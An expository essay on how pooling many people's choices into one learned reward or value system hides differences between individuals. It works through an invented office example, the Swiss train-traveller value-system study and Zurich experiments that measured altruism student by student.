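Large surveys also find that people within a group differ more from one another than group averages do. In Falk and colleagues' survey, differences between countries accounted for 12.3 per cent of the variation in altruism, and differences among people in the same country accounted for the rest. For the other traits, the between-country share ranged from 7 per cent for willingness to punish unfair treatment to 13.5 per cent for patience. The survey used nationally representative samples, whereas the cooks came from three online platforms and had a median age of 28.

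Yet when the researchers compared every possible pair of countries, 80 per cent of the differences in average altruism were statistically significant at the 1 per cent level. Even countries with significantly different averages have populations that overlap a great deal in altruism.

These shares understate the importance of countries, because random errors in people's answers count as variation within a country. Falk and colleagues discuss a correction that divides the between-country share by the measure's reliability, meaning how well a person's answers on one occasion predict their answers on another. Single questions of this type usually have a reliability of 0.5 to 0.6, which would raise the share for altruism to between 20 and 25 per cent. Even a pessimistic reliability of 0.33 would raise it only to about 37 per cent. In the cooking game, the same correction with a reliability of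 0.33 would raise the label's share from 4 per cent to about 11.

The survey also illustrates how the direction of a group difference can depend on what is measured. The United States, Canada and Australia together scored 0.26 standard deviations above the world average for altruism, and the countries grouped as South America scored 0.05 below it. In the kitchen game, Latino players were the more generous group. Both results can hold, because Latinos in the US are a different population from people in South America, and giving to good causes is a different act from passing an onion to someone who needs it. But the survey is a reason not to read the onion result as a general ranking of the two cultures.

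In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) analysed three data sets, the largest with 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement about value priorities across countries, and concluded that this refutes strong claims that culture determines values. People nearly everywhere agreed that values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence were highly important. Only conformity values seemed suitable for measuring culture as a system of shared meanings.

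A pooled reward best describes a culture when its members agree with one another and differ from outsiders. If nearly everyone in the world agrees, the reward can describe the members well, but knowing their culture adds little information. When members disagree with one another, the average may still differ between cultures, but it describes few of the people in each. Fischer and Schwartz's evidence suggests that an engineer who wanted to learn a distinctively cultural value would do better to start with conformity than with most other values.

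Researchers can also measure how much two groups overlap. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, compared groups within categories such as gender, age and education on 22 social variables, including moral attitudes, human values and trust. Most groups were very similar, and the differences were largest between countries. In one example, from a summary of the research in Science Trends, about 86 per cent of British participants' responses had a match among Polish participants' responses. On the same scale, again assuming bell curves, the d of 0.40 in the cooking game corresponds to an overlap of about 84 per cent, so the Latino and White players were about as similar as the British and Polish participants in that example.

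### When a small difference matters

The gap between the groups still matters. A chef who depends on help from strangers would receive about 240 onions for every 1,000 soups delivered by players like the Latino participants, and about 140 for every 1,000 delivered by players like the White participants, regardless of which individuals gave them. National averages are informative in the same way. Falk and colleagues found that donations and volunteering across countries were correlated with average social preferences, even though most of the variation in those preferences lies within countries.

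Small differences between averages can also become large differences at the extremes. Suppose generosity in two groups follows bell curves whose averages are 0.4 standard deviations apart. If 2.3 per cent of the lower group reach a certain level of generosity, about 5.5 per cent of the higher group do, which is more than twice the share. A modest gap in the averages could therefore greatly affect how many people an organization finds when it needs unusually generous ones, such as volunteers for a demanding job.

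These arguments support using a group's average to predict totals, or to estimate how many people will pass a threshold when the spread is also known. They give much weaker support for using it in an AI system that works with one person at a time. Such a system would need to know how generous that person is, and in the cooking game the ethnic label reduced the typical error in guessing this by only about 2 per cent.

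## A group of two types, worked by hand

We can calculate exactly what a pooled reward captures and loses for a small invented group. The group is again the office of 100 colleagues, but now with two types of people. Each person chooses many times whether to share a spare sandwich. Everyone follows the noisy-choice model exactly, and each person's r, the reward for sharing minus the reward for keeping, stays constant.

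| | Members | r | How often they share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 80 | −3 | 4.7% |
| Generous | 20 | +2 | 88.1% |
| Whole office | 100 | | 21.4% |

### Two averages that describe nobody

The pooled reward, the single r that reproduces the office's sharing rate, is ln(0.214 / 0.786), or −1.30. The mean of the individual rewards is 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × 2, or −2.0. No one in the office has either value. The reluctant colleagues' reward is the closest to both, but they share less than a quarter as often as an agent with the pooled reward would.

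An agent with r = −2.0 would share 11.9 per cent of the time, little more than half as often as the office does. The gap arises because the curve that turns r into a sharing rate is nearly flat at the bottom and steep in the middle. Moving a colleague from −2 down to −3 lowers their sharing rate by 7 points, while moving one from −2 up to +2 raises it by 76. There are four reluctant colleagues for every generous one, but each large gain outweighs four small losses, so the office's sharing rate is 9.5 points above the rate at the mean r.

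The two averages can even have opposite signs. If 90 people had r = +0.5 and ten had r = −10, the mean would be −0.55, which favours keeping the sandwich. The pooled reward would be +0.24, which favours sharing, and the office would share 56 per cent of the time. The ten extreme values pull the mean down a long way, but they have a limited effect on the pooled reward because a person's probability of sharing can't fall below zero.

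A model with a common reward plus a personal deviation for each person does not by itself identify the group's true value. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that, in their model of this kind, no value fits better than the true common reward, but other values fit equally well. In the office, a common reward of −2.0 with deviations of −1 and +4 predicts the same behaviour as a common reward of −1.30 with deviations of −1.7 and +3.3, because only the sums affect what people do. The designer has to choose what "common" means, for example by requiring the deviations to average zero.

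### Ten lunches

An agent with the pooled reward shares at 21.4 per cent of lunches, exactly as often as the office does. Over ten lunches, the agent and a randomly chosen member both share 2.14 times on average, but the spread around that average is very different for the two.

The agent decides independently at each lunch, so the variance of the number of times it shares in ten lunches is 10 × 0.214 × 0.786, or 1.7. For a randomly chosen member, the variance is 11.7. Only 0.6 of that comes from individuals varying between lunches, and the other 11.1 comes from the difference between the types, because a reluctant colleague shares about once in twenty lunches and a generous one almost nine times in ten.

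| Shares in ten lunches | Agent with the pooled reward | Real members |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 49% |
| One | 24% | 25% |
| Two or three | 52% | 6% |
| Four to seven | 15% | 2% |
| Eight or more | 0.01% | 18% |

The agent most often shares two or three times, which is rare among the people it learned from. About one member in six shares at least eight times, which the agent would do about once in 7,700 attempts.

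Because people are consistent, what they do today also helps predict what they will do tomorrow. If a randomly chosen member shares today, that person is probably generous, and the chance that they share tomorrow is 73 per cent. If they keep the sandwich today, the chance is 7 per cent. The agent's chance of sharing tomorrow is 21.4 per cent whatever it does today.

### When sharing becomes easier

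Now suppose the company moves everyone onto one floor, so that sharing no longer means climbing the stairs, and that this adds 1.3 to everyone's r and changes nothing else. The pooled reward rises from −1.30 to 0, so it predicts that the office will share half of its sandwiches. But the reluctant colleagues, now at r = −1.7, share 15 per cent of the time, and the generous ones, now at r = 3.3, share 96 per cent of the time. The office as a whole shares 32 per cent of its sandwiches.

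| Change in everyone's r | Office shares | Pooled reward predicts | Mean of individual rewards predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.3 | 14% | 7% | 4% |
| 0 | 21% | 21% | 12% |
| +1.3 | 32% | 50% | 33% |
| +3 | 60% | 85% | 73% |

The pooled reward responds too strongly in both directions. The mean of individual rewards comes close at +1.3, but the other rows show that this is a coincidence.

This happens because a change in effort most influences people who share about half the time, and nobody in the office is close to that. The generous colleagues already shared nearly always, and most of the reluctant ones would need a much larger change to start sharing often. The pooled reward represents everyone as moderately undecided, so its prediction changes much more.

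For small changes, the size of the overreaction follows from a simple identity. If p is a person's sharing rate, adding a small amount to r raises p by that amount times p(1 − p). Let p̄ be the average rate in the group. Then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p between people

0.168 = 0.057 + 0.111

The left side is the pooled agent's sensitivity, and the average of p(1 − p) is the real group's, so the agent reacts about three times too strongly. The difference between the two sensitivities is the variance between people, which also makes members consistent from lunch to lunch. Two choices by the same person have a correlation of 0.111 / 0.168, or 0.66, and the real group responds 1 − 0.66, or 34 per cent, as strongly as the agent. This relationship holds for any group that follows the noisy-choice model, as long as the change adds the same small amount to everyone's r. A researcher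 could therefore estimate the overreaction in advance by watching each person choose twice.

Pooled rewards can also give the wrong answer about which of two groups will share more. In a second office, everyone has r = −1.5 and shares 18 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent in the two-type office. After the same move to one floor, the second office shares 45 per cent of the time and the two-type office 32 per cent. Based on the pooled rewards of −1.5 and −1.30, we would have expected the two-type office to keep sharing more. Nobody's values changed, and each office's pooled reward was exactly right before the move. This is a reason for caution when researchers use pooled rewards learned in a kitchen to compare two groups in a donation game.

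The economists' representative agent has the same problem. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, points out that an agent whose choices match the group's total today may not match the group's total reaction to a new policy. He cites a study of margin requirements, which limit how much borrowed money investors may use to buy shares. The rules affected only some investors, so the representative investor who fitted the market before the change no longer fitted it afterwards. In the office, the sharing rate rises to 23 per cent if the 1.3 reaches only the generous colleagues and to 30 per cent if it reaches only the reluctant ones, a difference the pooled reward cannot represent.

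Kirman also warns that when a representative-agent model fails a test, researchers can't tell whether the theory of behaviour was wrong or only the assumption that one individual can represent everyone. A researcher who expected 50 per cent after the move and saw 32 might conclude that people are irrational, or that they value sharing less on the new floor. Both conclusions would be false here, because everyone follows the noisy-choice model exactly.

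One of his examples, from the economist Michael Jerison, has two people whose combined purchases look exactly like those of one rational consumer. That consumer prefers situation A to situation B, but both people prefer B to A. This can't happen in a single choice between sharing and keeping, because if every member's r is negative, the pooled reward is negative too. In richer settings, however, a pooled reward can match a group's total choices and still rank outcomes differently from every member.

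### The statisticians' correction

Statisticians call the two sides of this gap individual-level and population-average coefficients. In a logistic regression, which uses the same S-shaped curve as the noisy-choice model, the individual-level coefficient describes how much a change shifts one person's r, and the population-average coefficient describes how much it shifts the r implied by the whole group's rate. In the office, the move shifts every individual's r by 1.3. The group's rate rises from 21.4 to 31.6 per cent, so the r implied by that rate rises from −1.30 to −0.77, a shift of only 0.53. Both shifts are correct, the first for each individual and the second for the group's rate.

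*Risk prediction in multicentre studies when there is confounding by cluster* explains that population-average and individual-level coefficients are equal in linear models but not in logistic ones. In a linear model, averaging the people and then applying a change gives the same answer as applying the change to each person and then averaging. In a logistic model where people differ only in their baseline, the population-average coefficient is closer to zero than the individual-level one.

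Zeger, Liang and Albert derived an approximate conversion in 1988 for groups in which the individual values follow a bell curve. *Multilevel logistic regression modelling to quantify variation in malaria prevalence in Ethiopia* uses it to turn coefficients for particular areas into population-wide ones. Applied to rewards, it says

pooled reward ≈ mean of individual rewards / √(1 + 0.346σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of r across people, and 0.346 is a rounded value of 16² × 3 / (15π)². The same divisor applies to the effect of a change that shifts everyone's r equally.

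The more people differ, the more the formula shrinks the mean towards zero. The shrinkage is 4 per cent when σ is 0.5, 14 per cent when σ is 1 and 35 per cent when σ is 2. The two-type office has a mean of −2.0 and a σ of 2, so the formula gives −1.30, the same as its actual pooled reward. That agreement is partly luck, because two separate groups don't form a bell curve. Even for a bell curve with the same mean and σ, the formula would be slightly off, because the pooled reward would be −1.24.

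The formula's lucky match with the two-type office ends when sharing becomes easier. The formula predicts that adding 1.3 to everyone's r will shift the group's implied r by 0.84. In a bell-curve group the shift is 0.81, and sharing rises from 22 to 40 per cent. In the two-type office the shift is 0.53. The two groups have the same mean and spread and nearly the same pooled reward, but the bell-curve group contains many undecided people and the office has none. A designer therefore needs to know the shape of the distribution, as well as its spread, to predict how a group will respond. The same problem arises when one reward is fitted to many people's ratings of a chatbot's answers, because the usual model of those ratings uses the same curve to convert rewards into choice probabilities.

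### Longer sequences

The office's lunches are separate choices, whereas IRL usually learns from sequences of actions. Suppose a demonstration is now one person's ten lunches. There are 1,024 possible sequences of sharing and keeping, and the reward counts the shares. Many probability distributions over those sequences average 2.14 shares, and the office's actual distribution is one of them.

Maximum-entropy IRL picks the most random of these distributions, which here means ten independent choices, each with a 21.4 per cent chance of sharing. The variance of 1.7 comes from the method, so more demonstrations would not correct it. Ziebart and colleagues note that an earlier feature-matching method often had to mix several policies to match the demonstrators' averages, and they count it as an advantage that theirs produces "a single stochastic policy". That is an advantage if the data came from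 one person with some random error. But the earlier method would not have recovered the office's types either, since many different mixtures match the same averages.

More generally, a group and a single agent with no memory can have the same average visits. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that, under mild conditions, a memoryless agent can reproduce the average visits of any agent, however complicated. This includes an agent that picks one of many policies at random at the start of each sequence and keeps it throughout, which describes drawing a member from a group well. The memoryless agent also earns the same average total reward as the group, whatever the reward function.

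Laroche and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that repeats one action a fixed number of times and then stops. Suppose a runner always does four laps and then goes home. A memoryless agent that goes home with probability one fifth at each decision point also averages four laps, but it runs exactly four only 8 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent of the time it goes home without running at all.

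A designer can recover some of the lost information by adding past choices to the description of each situation. If the office agent's situation included what it did at the previous lunch, it could learn to share on the second day 73 per cent of the time if it had shared on the first, and 7 per cent of the time if it had not. Its behaviour would look much more like a real member's, but its reward would represent the pattern as a habit. If a manager persuaded a reluctant colleague to share once, the chance of sharing the next day would be 73 per cent under the agent's reward, but the colleague's actual chance would return to 4.7 per cent. In the cooking game, even this partial repair was impossible because the researchers cut the recordings so that each trace covered a single onion.

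All these calculations average how often people do something. Some methods also average the actions themselves, which can be worse. If half of a group's drivers pass a parked van on the left and half on the right, the average steering angle points at the van. Freymuth, Becker and Neumann (2021), in *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards*, show this kind of failure in a route-planning task, where a model that can represent only one path fits the average of several efficient ones. They propose learning a reward with several peaks, built as a sum of corrections. In a simulation where a walker could go up or down at each of five steps, an agent trained on the finished reward found good routes that the method had not explored during learning. Such a reward remains useful if something blocks one of the routes. A single reward function can represent several good ways to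 do a task, but it doesn't record which person prefers which.

### When pooling is harmless

Pooling does little damage when members are nearly alike, even if they aren't identical. Suppose the 80 reluctant colleagues had r = −1.5 and the 20 generous ones r = −0.5. The generous colleagues would share twice as often as the reluctant ones, and the office as a whole would share 22 per cent of the time, almost the same as before. After the move to one floor, the pooled reward would predict 51 per cent, and the actual figure would be 50. Over ten lunches, the number of times a randomly chosen member shares would have a variance of 2.3, against 1.7 for the pooled agent.

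Pooling is also harmless, however much people differ, when the designer only needs an average and the setting stays the same. If a canteen serves 1,000 different people drawn at random from a large population with the office's mix of types, and each chooses once, it can expect 214 shared sandwiches. The pooled reward also gives the correct spread around that number, because no one chooses twice. If 100 such people choose ten times each, the expected total is still 214, but its standard deviation is 34 rather than the 13 that the pooled reward implies. A canteen that sized its reserve using the pooled reward would then run short more often than planned.

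"The same setting" has to include the same mix of people. If half the generous members left and reluctant ones replaced them, sharing would fall from 21 to 13 per cent without anyone changing their mind.

In economics, exact aggregation under changing conditions requires much stronger assumptions. Kirman gives the example of consumers who have identical tastes and whose spending on each good rises in a straight line with income. Moving income from one person to another then leaves total demand unchanged, so one consumer can represent them all. He doubts many economists would find such assumptions plausible. A straight-line relationship is even harder to justify for sharing rates, which can't go below 0 or above 100 per cent.

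The pooled reward is also a sensible starting point for predicting the choices of a person nobody has observed. According to *Risk prediction in multicentre studies when there is confounding by cluster*, predictions specific to one medical centre are more accurate than population-average ones if the centre's own effect is well estimated, but they are available only for centres in the original data, so a researcher can use the population average for a new centre. Similarly, 21.4 per cent is the best available forecast for the first lunch of a newcomer drawn from the same mix of people. An agent that still used this figure after watching the newcomer for a week would be ignoring its most useful evidence, which is the newcomer's own choices.

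## Swiss train travellers: one value system or three

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, sorted train travellers into a few types by their choices and learned a set of values for each type. They also fitted one set of values to all the travellers, so pooling the group can be compared directly with splitting it.

### The survey and the three values

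In a Swiss survey, 388 travellers each answered nine questions, giving 3,492 answers in total. Each question asked which of two hypothetical train trips they preferred. The trips differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the interval between trains).

The researchers assumed that three values guided these answers: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. A faster route scores higher on time efficiency, a cheaper one scores higher on cost efficiency, and one with both fewer changes and a shorter headway scores higher on comfort. Neural networks learned to compute these three scores from a route's four features, consistent with these definitions. A route's scores are the same for every traveller.

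What differs between travellers is the value system, a set of three weights that add up to 1:

total score = w₁ × time score + w₂ × cost score + w₃ × comfort score

A value system predicts that a traveller will prefer the route with the higher total. The researchers fitted the weights with the noisy-choice model, which is also called the Bradley–Terry model when there are two options. A value system is therefore a restricted kind of reward function, learned from single choices instead of sequences of actions.

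### Representativeness and conciseness

Representativeness is the share of a person's choices that their assigned value system predicts correctly, averaged over everyone. If it predicts eight of one traveller's nine choices and six of another's nine, their average representativeness is 78 per cent. Random guessing would give 50 per cent.

Conciseness measures how far apart the value systems are. For each pair of systems, the researchers calculate the share of survey questions on which the two would lead to different route choices. The smallest of these shares is the conciseness. It is zero if any two systems always agree, which makes one of them redundant, and it is undefined if there is only one system.

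Adding types usually raises representativeness and lowers conciseness. To balance the two, the researchers divide conciseness by the share of choices the systems fail to predict, and look for the number of types with the highest ratio.

### One, two or three

| Value system | Weights (time, cost, comfort) | Travellers | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 0, 0, 0.99 | 388 | 80.7% |
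| Comfort type | 0.02, 0.05, 0.92 | 262 | 86.5% |
| Time type | 0.70, 0.04, 0.26 | 88 | 79.7% |
| Cost type | 0.05, 0.89, 0.06 | 38 | 81.6% |
| Three types together | | 388 | 84.5% |

These are averages over ten training runs. Two types, which the table leaves out, predicted 81.5 per cent of choices.

The single value system predicts travellers' choices almost as well as the three types do. It predicts about 7.3 of a traveller's nine choices, compared with 7.6 for the three types. A railway that wanted only a rough estimate of how passengers would divide between two routes might not need the extra types.

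But the single system gives no weight to time or cost, which matter most to about a third of the travellers. For these people, the gain from using separate types is probably larger than the small average gain. If the single system predicts the choices of the 262 comfort travellers as well as their own type does, it is right only about 69 per cent of the time for the other 126, compared with 80 per cent for the types fitted to them. This is an estimate from the published totals, because Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues do not report the single system's accuracy for each type. A travel app that used the single system would keep offering the more comfortable train to a traveller on a tight budget.

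In the two-type office, the pooled reward fell between the types and matched neither. Here it almost exactly matches the largest type and does not reflect the travellers who care about time and money. An average of the three types' weights, weighted by the size of each type, would at least reflect them, giving 0.69 to comfort, 0.18 to time and 0.13 to cost.

Weights are also easy to misread because they depend on the scale of each score. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who weights efficiency twice as heavily as sustainability. A short route through a congested city scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway even though it is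 less efficient. Likewise, a weight of 0.92 on comfort does not mean that comfort accounts for 92 per cent of what a traveller cares about.

### Assign, refit, repeat

The travellers did not come with labels that said which type they belonged to. The algorithm has to learn the types and their members at the same time, and it does this by alternating between the two:

1. Start with a provisional set of value systems.
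2. Assign each traveller to the system that best predicts their choices.
3. Refit each system to the travellers now assigned to it, while also pushing the systems apart to raise conciseness.
4. Return to step 2 and repeat.

This is a version of expectation-maximization (EM), a standard way to fit a model when some information is missing. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adapted it from a method for training language models on the preferences of different groups of people. Their version assigns each traveller to one type. A full mixture model would give each traveller a probability of belonging to each type, which is more informative for someone whose nine choices fit two types about equally well.

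EM can settle on a poor grouping because each step only improves on the one before. If the first guess puts time-minded and cost-minded travellers in the same group, the refitted value system may fit both well enough that they stay together. To get out of a poor grouping, the researchers keep several candidate groupings. They sometimes alter one at random, by adding or removing a type or changing the weights, and then run the steps again.

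The algorithm always used as many types as the researchers allowed, from two up to twelve, because in step 2 an additional type can only give a traveller another chance of a better match. The researchers therefore had to choose the number themselves. Their ratio was highest with two types, but they preferred three because the second type had barely improved the predictions.

The ratio can be higher for two types than for three because it rises when value systems disagree more, as well as when they predict choices better. The three systems have a conciseness of 0.43, which gives a ratio of about 2.8. Two systems that miss 18.5 per cent of choices have a higher ratio only if they disagree on more than half of the questions. Even then, they can add less than one percentage point to the share of choices that a single system predicts correctly.

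### What the comfort score could absorb

In 28 per cent of the questions, neither route had both fewer changes and a shorter headway, so the definition of comfort did not determine which was more comfortable. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues let the model rank these routes on comfort in whatever way best predicted travellers' choices. If travellers tended to choose the cheaper route in these questions, the model could learn to rank it as more comfortable. The researchers suggest that this freedom may explain why the single value system put all its weight on comfort.

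The freedom can't explain all of the single system's 80.7 per cent accuracy. Even if the system predicted every one of those answers correctly, it must also have predicted at least 73 per cent of the others correctly. In those other questions, most travellers chose the more comfortable route, which had fewer changes and more frequent trains. Some may have chosen it because it was also faster.

Further experiments in the paper's supplement show how much the comparison depends on the definitions. When the researchers enforced the definitions less strictly, the single system's weights became 0.15 for time, 0.35 for cost and 0.50 for comfort, and it predicted 89.5 per cent of choices. Three systems trained the same way predicted only 86.4 per cent. All three could have matched the single system by copying it, so their lower accuracy must come from the training and not from the travellers. One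 likely cause is the pressure during training to keep the systems different. With the looser enforcement, the single system's time score also agreed with actual travel times in only 64 per cent of comparisons.

The researchers also dropped the three values and fitted one unrestricted reward to everybody's choices. It matched 96.4 per cent of them, far more than the three types did. The better match does not necessarily mean that the travellers agreed in a way the three-value model was too crude to show, because no two travellers answered the same question. If a cost-minded traveller picks a cheap, slow train and a time-minded one picks a fast, expensive train from a different pair, a flexible reward can score both chosen trains highly. The two travellers would contradict each other only if they faced the same pair. The network could also have memorized many of the answers, since it had roughly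 2,700 adjustable weights (calculated from the published network sizes) for 3,492 answers.

### Scores on the same choices

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report no test on choices that the model did not see during training, which would be an easy way to check whether it had memorized its data. The figures of 80.7, 81.5 and 84.5 per cent were all measured on the same answers that the algorithm used to fit the value systems and assign travellers to them.

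This favours the three types, because the assignment step picks the best of three systems for each traveller after seeing all nine answers. If travellers answered by tossing a coin, a single value system would match 50 per cent of their answers on average. With three unrelated systems, we would match 64 per cent by picking the best one for each traveller, without having learned anything about what the travellers wanted.

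The effect must be much smaller for real travellers, whose choices are more consistent than coin flips. Two types also allow some lucky matches, and they raised the score by only 0.8 points. Training may even have put the larger models at a disadvantage, because the single system had 5,000 rounds of adjustment, while each grouping with several types had about 1,000 at most and also had to keep its value systems distinct. Still, the whole advantage of three types over one is 3.8 points, or about one more correct prediction for every three travellers, and we can't tell from the published results how much of it would remain with new questions.

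A researcher could test this with the existing data by assigning each traveller to a type based on six answers, predicting the other three, and repeating this with different sets of three. If the advantage remained, the types would be useful for predicting what a traveller does next.

### Business trips and shopping

The types here came from the travellers' choices, unlike the ethnic labels in the cooking game. The researchers only afterwards compared them with the survey's records of each traveller's household income, access to a car, and reason for the trip (commuting, shopping, business or leisure).

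Business travellers made up 23 per cent of the time type but 9 per cent of the whole sample. People of this type also had higher incomes than average and more often had a car available. Shoppers made up 16 per cent of the cost type, twice their share of the sample, and people of this type had lower incomes and less often had a car available. Both patterns make sense, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues treat them as a sign that the types reflect real differences between travellers.

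The match with business trips is strong evidence. About 20 of the 88 people in the time type were travelling on business, and a random group of that size would have contained about eight. The match with shopping is much weaker, because only six of 38 people (16 per cent) were shoppers. A random group of 38 would include about three on average, and six or more about one time in thirteen. The researchers found the same patterns in all their training runs, but each run used the same 388 people.

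Trip purpose would also have been a poor substitute for the types. About 24 of the 32 shoppers belonged to the comfort type and roughly half of the business travellers belonged to the time type, but 68 of the 88 travellers in the time type were not on business. A designer who pooled the travellers into business and non-business groups would have put those 68 in the wrong group.

The survey recorded one trip purpose per person, which applied to all nine questions. A type may therefore describe the trip more than the traveller. Someone who pays for a fast train to a meeting on Tuesday may take the cheapest one to visit friends on Saturday, and nine questions about the Tuesday trip can't show this. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest value systems that adapt to context as a topic for future work. Islam has developed a related method for students and hospital patients that divides each demonstration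 into stretches, each with its own reward. This method predicted decisions better than methods that assume one fixed reward.

### Several intentions in one data set

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning had used the assign-and-refit idea well before the Swiss study. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) used EM to sort unlabelled demonstrations by the reward function behind them, which they call an intention. Their algorithm works with whole sequences of actions instead of survey answers. They demonstrated it by learning a human driver's preferences in a simple highway simulator.

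This approach requires the designer to know the number of reward functions in advance, according to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, removed that requirement with a Dirichlet process, a probability model that sets no limit on the number of types. Before the model takes a demonstration's content into account, the demonstration's chance of joining each existing type is proportional to the number of demonstrations already there, and its chance of starting a new type is proportional to a constant α. If α is 1 and the model has already sorted 99 demonstrations, the next one has a 1 per cent chance of starting a new type. The model then adjusts these chances according to how well each reward function explains the demonstration.

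New types therefore appear only when the existing ones explain a demonstration badly, which partly guards against the Swiss algorithm's tendency to use every type it is allowed. The designer still influences the number of types through α. Once the model has learned the types, it can estimate a reward for a new demonstration without starting again. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also left the number of types open, and used neural networks to represent the rewards.

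These methods recover the correct types when the types are distinct and the researchers have created them. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) generated demonstrations from two reward functions in a small grid world. Their program scored 1 on a scale where 1 is perfect sorting and 0 is no better than chance. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL had to score 0, because a method that fits one reward puts every demonstration in the same group. It is harder to choose how many types to use for people such as the Swiss travellers, because nobody knows the right answer and there may be no distinct types at all.

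### Simulated firefighters and drivers

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extended the Swiss method to sequences of decisions and this time held out half of the data for testing. They simulated 15 firefighters who had five value systems between them, which balanced professional good practice against saving lives at any cost. They also simulated 28 drivers, with 14 value systems, who weighed reaching their destination against safety and comfort. Each simulated person compared pairs of action sequences and said which they preferred overall and which better served each value.

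The 2025 algorithm predicted 91.5 per cent of the held-out preferences for the firefighters and 77.1 per cent for the drivers. A version of it that merges nearly identical types also tended to find too few types. The new method predicted 96.8 per cent for the firefighters and 90.8 per cent for the drivers. It found four or five types of firefighter, close to the true number, but only four to six of the 14 types of driver. A set of types can thus predict nine choices in ten and still group together many people whose values differ.

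Agents trained on the rewards learned by the older algorithm performed so badly that the paper calls their behaviour "incompetent", even though the firefighter rewards had predicted more than nine in ten held-out preferences. An agent that maximizes a reward seeks out whatever scores highest, including behaviour that nobody recorded and that the reward scores too high by mistake. The new method reduces this problem by regularly asking the simulated people to compare sequences that the agent has produced. The Swiss scores measure only how well a value system predicts choices between two given trains, so they give little indication of how an agent would plan a journey with it.

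The method in the 2026 article with the motorway example goes further and learns a separate value system for each person. It first learns from comparisons what each value means, and all the simulated people share these meanings. It then applies maximum-entropy IRL to each person's demonstrations separately to find that person's weights. With only two or three weights per person, this should need much less data than learning a complete reward function for each person.

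The saving depends on people agreeing about what each value means. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge in the Swiss study that people in a multicultural society may not agree. Travel time means the same to every passenger, but one person may understand fairness as a balance of give and take and another as an equal division of the work. If a model uses the same fairness score for both, it will treat their disagreement about what is fair as a difference in how much they care about fairness.

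## Altruism measured person by person

Learning a separate reward function for each person avoids averaging, but each function has to be estimated from that person's choices alone. Economists who study generosity have tested whether such individual estimates are worth making. Their experiments are easier to interpret than the cooking game because the researchers set how much money each option gives to each person and only have to infer how much people care about someone else's share.

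### Generosity at different prices

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, analysed the choices of 160 students in Zurich who divided money between themselves and an anonymous partner. In one choice, a student could take 10.10 Swiss francs and leave the partner 1.90, or take 7.30 and leave 4.70. The second option cost the student one franc for every franc the partner gained. Other choices had a different cost per franc, or left the student with less than the partner.

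Each student made 117 choices of this kind. In two-thirds of them, the student decided what to do if the partner had first acted kindly or unkindly, for example by giving up the chance to impose a split of 5.90 and 6.10. The students faced the same choices again three months later. In each session, the researchers picked three of each student's choices at random and paid them out.

The model behind the estimates is equivalent to

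value of an option = own money + λ × partner's money

where λ is the highest price the person would pay to give the partner one franc. Someone with a λ of 0.5 would pay up to half a franc. The researchers let λ depend on whether the student was ahead of the partner or behind, and on how the partner had acted. They fitted this model to the choices in three ways: once for everybody together, once as a mixture model with three types, and once for each student separately.

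| | Share of students | λ when ahead | λ when behind | λ when ahead, after a kind act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average person | 100% | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Strongly altruistic | 40% | 0.86 | 0.19 | 1.59 |
| Moderately altruistic | 47% | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Averse to being behind | 12% | −0.13 | −0.30 | 0.02 |

These values come from the first session's estimates. For the smallest type, only the value when behind differs clearly from zero.

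The average person falls between the two large types and resembles neither. At a price of 0.39 francs, a little over 40 per cent of the students gave money when they were ahead. The average person is close to indifferent at that price, so in the one-person model the figure arises because everyone chooses almost at random. In the three-type model, it arises because the strongly altruistic students usually give and the others usually keep the money.

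The average also hides who returns a favour. After a kind act, the strongly altruistic students nearly doubled what they would give up, while the moderately altruistic ones did not change. The average person's λ rose from 0.35 to 0.50, which looks like a mild and general tendency to reciprocate.

The average even has the wrong sign for the students who are averse to being behind. When the partner has more money, they would pay to reduce it. Bruhin and colleagues say these students would pay 78 cents per dollar of reduction, but the paper's own formula gives about 30 cents, which is the figure in the table. The one-person model treats these choices as random mistakes by a mildly generous person. This error can matter even when the goal is to predict a total, because a few people who reject unfair offers can make it worthwhile for selfish people to offer fair ones.

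For students who were behind, the mean of the individually estimated weights corresponds to a λ of about 0.02, compared with 0.09 for the average person and about 0.06 for the median student. A few students with strongly negative weights pull the mean down, much as the ten extreme colleagues did in the invented office.

### Predicting the next game

Three types suited these students best by two tests. The sorting was cleanest with three, with almost every student clearly in one type, and the types' estimated preferences stayed about the same three months later, apart from a less stable response to kindness. With two or four types, the estimates shifted significantly between the sessions. Of the 160 students, 121 (76 per cent) fell into the same type both times, compared with about 41 per cent expected by chance. Only nine of the 19 students in the smallest type stayed in it.

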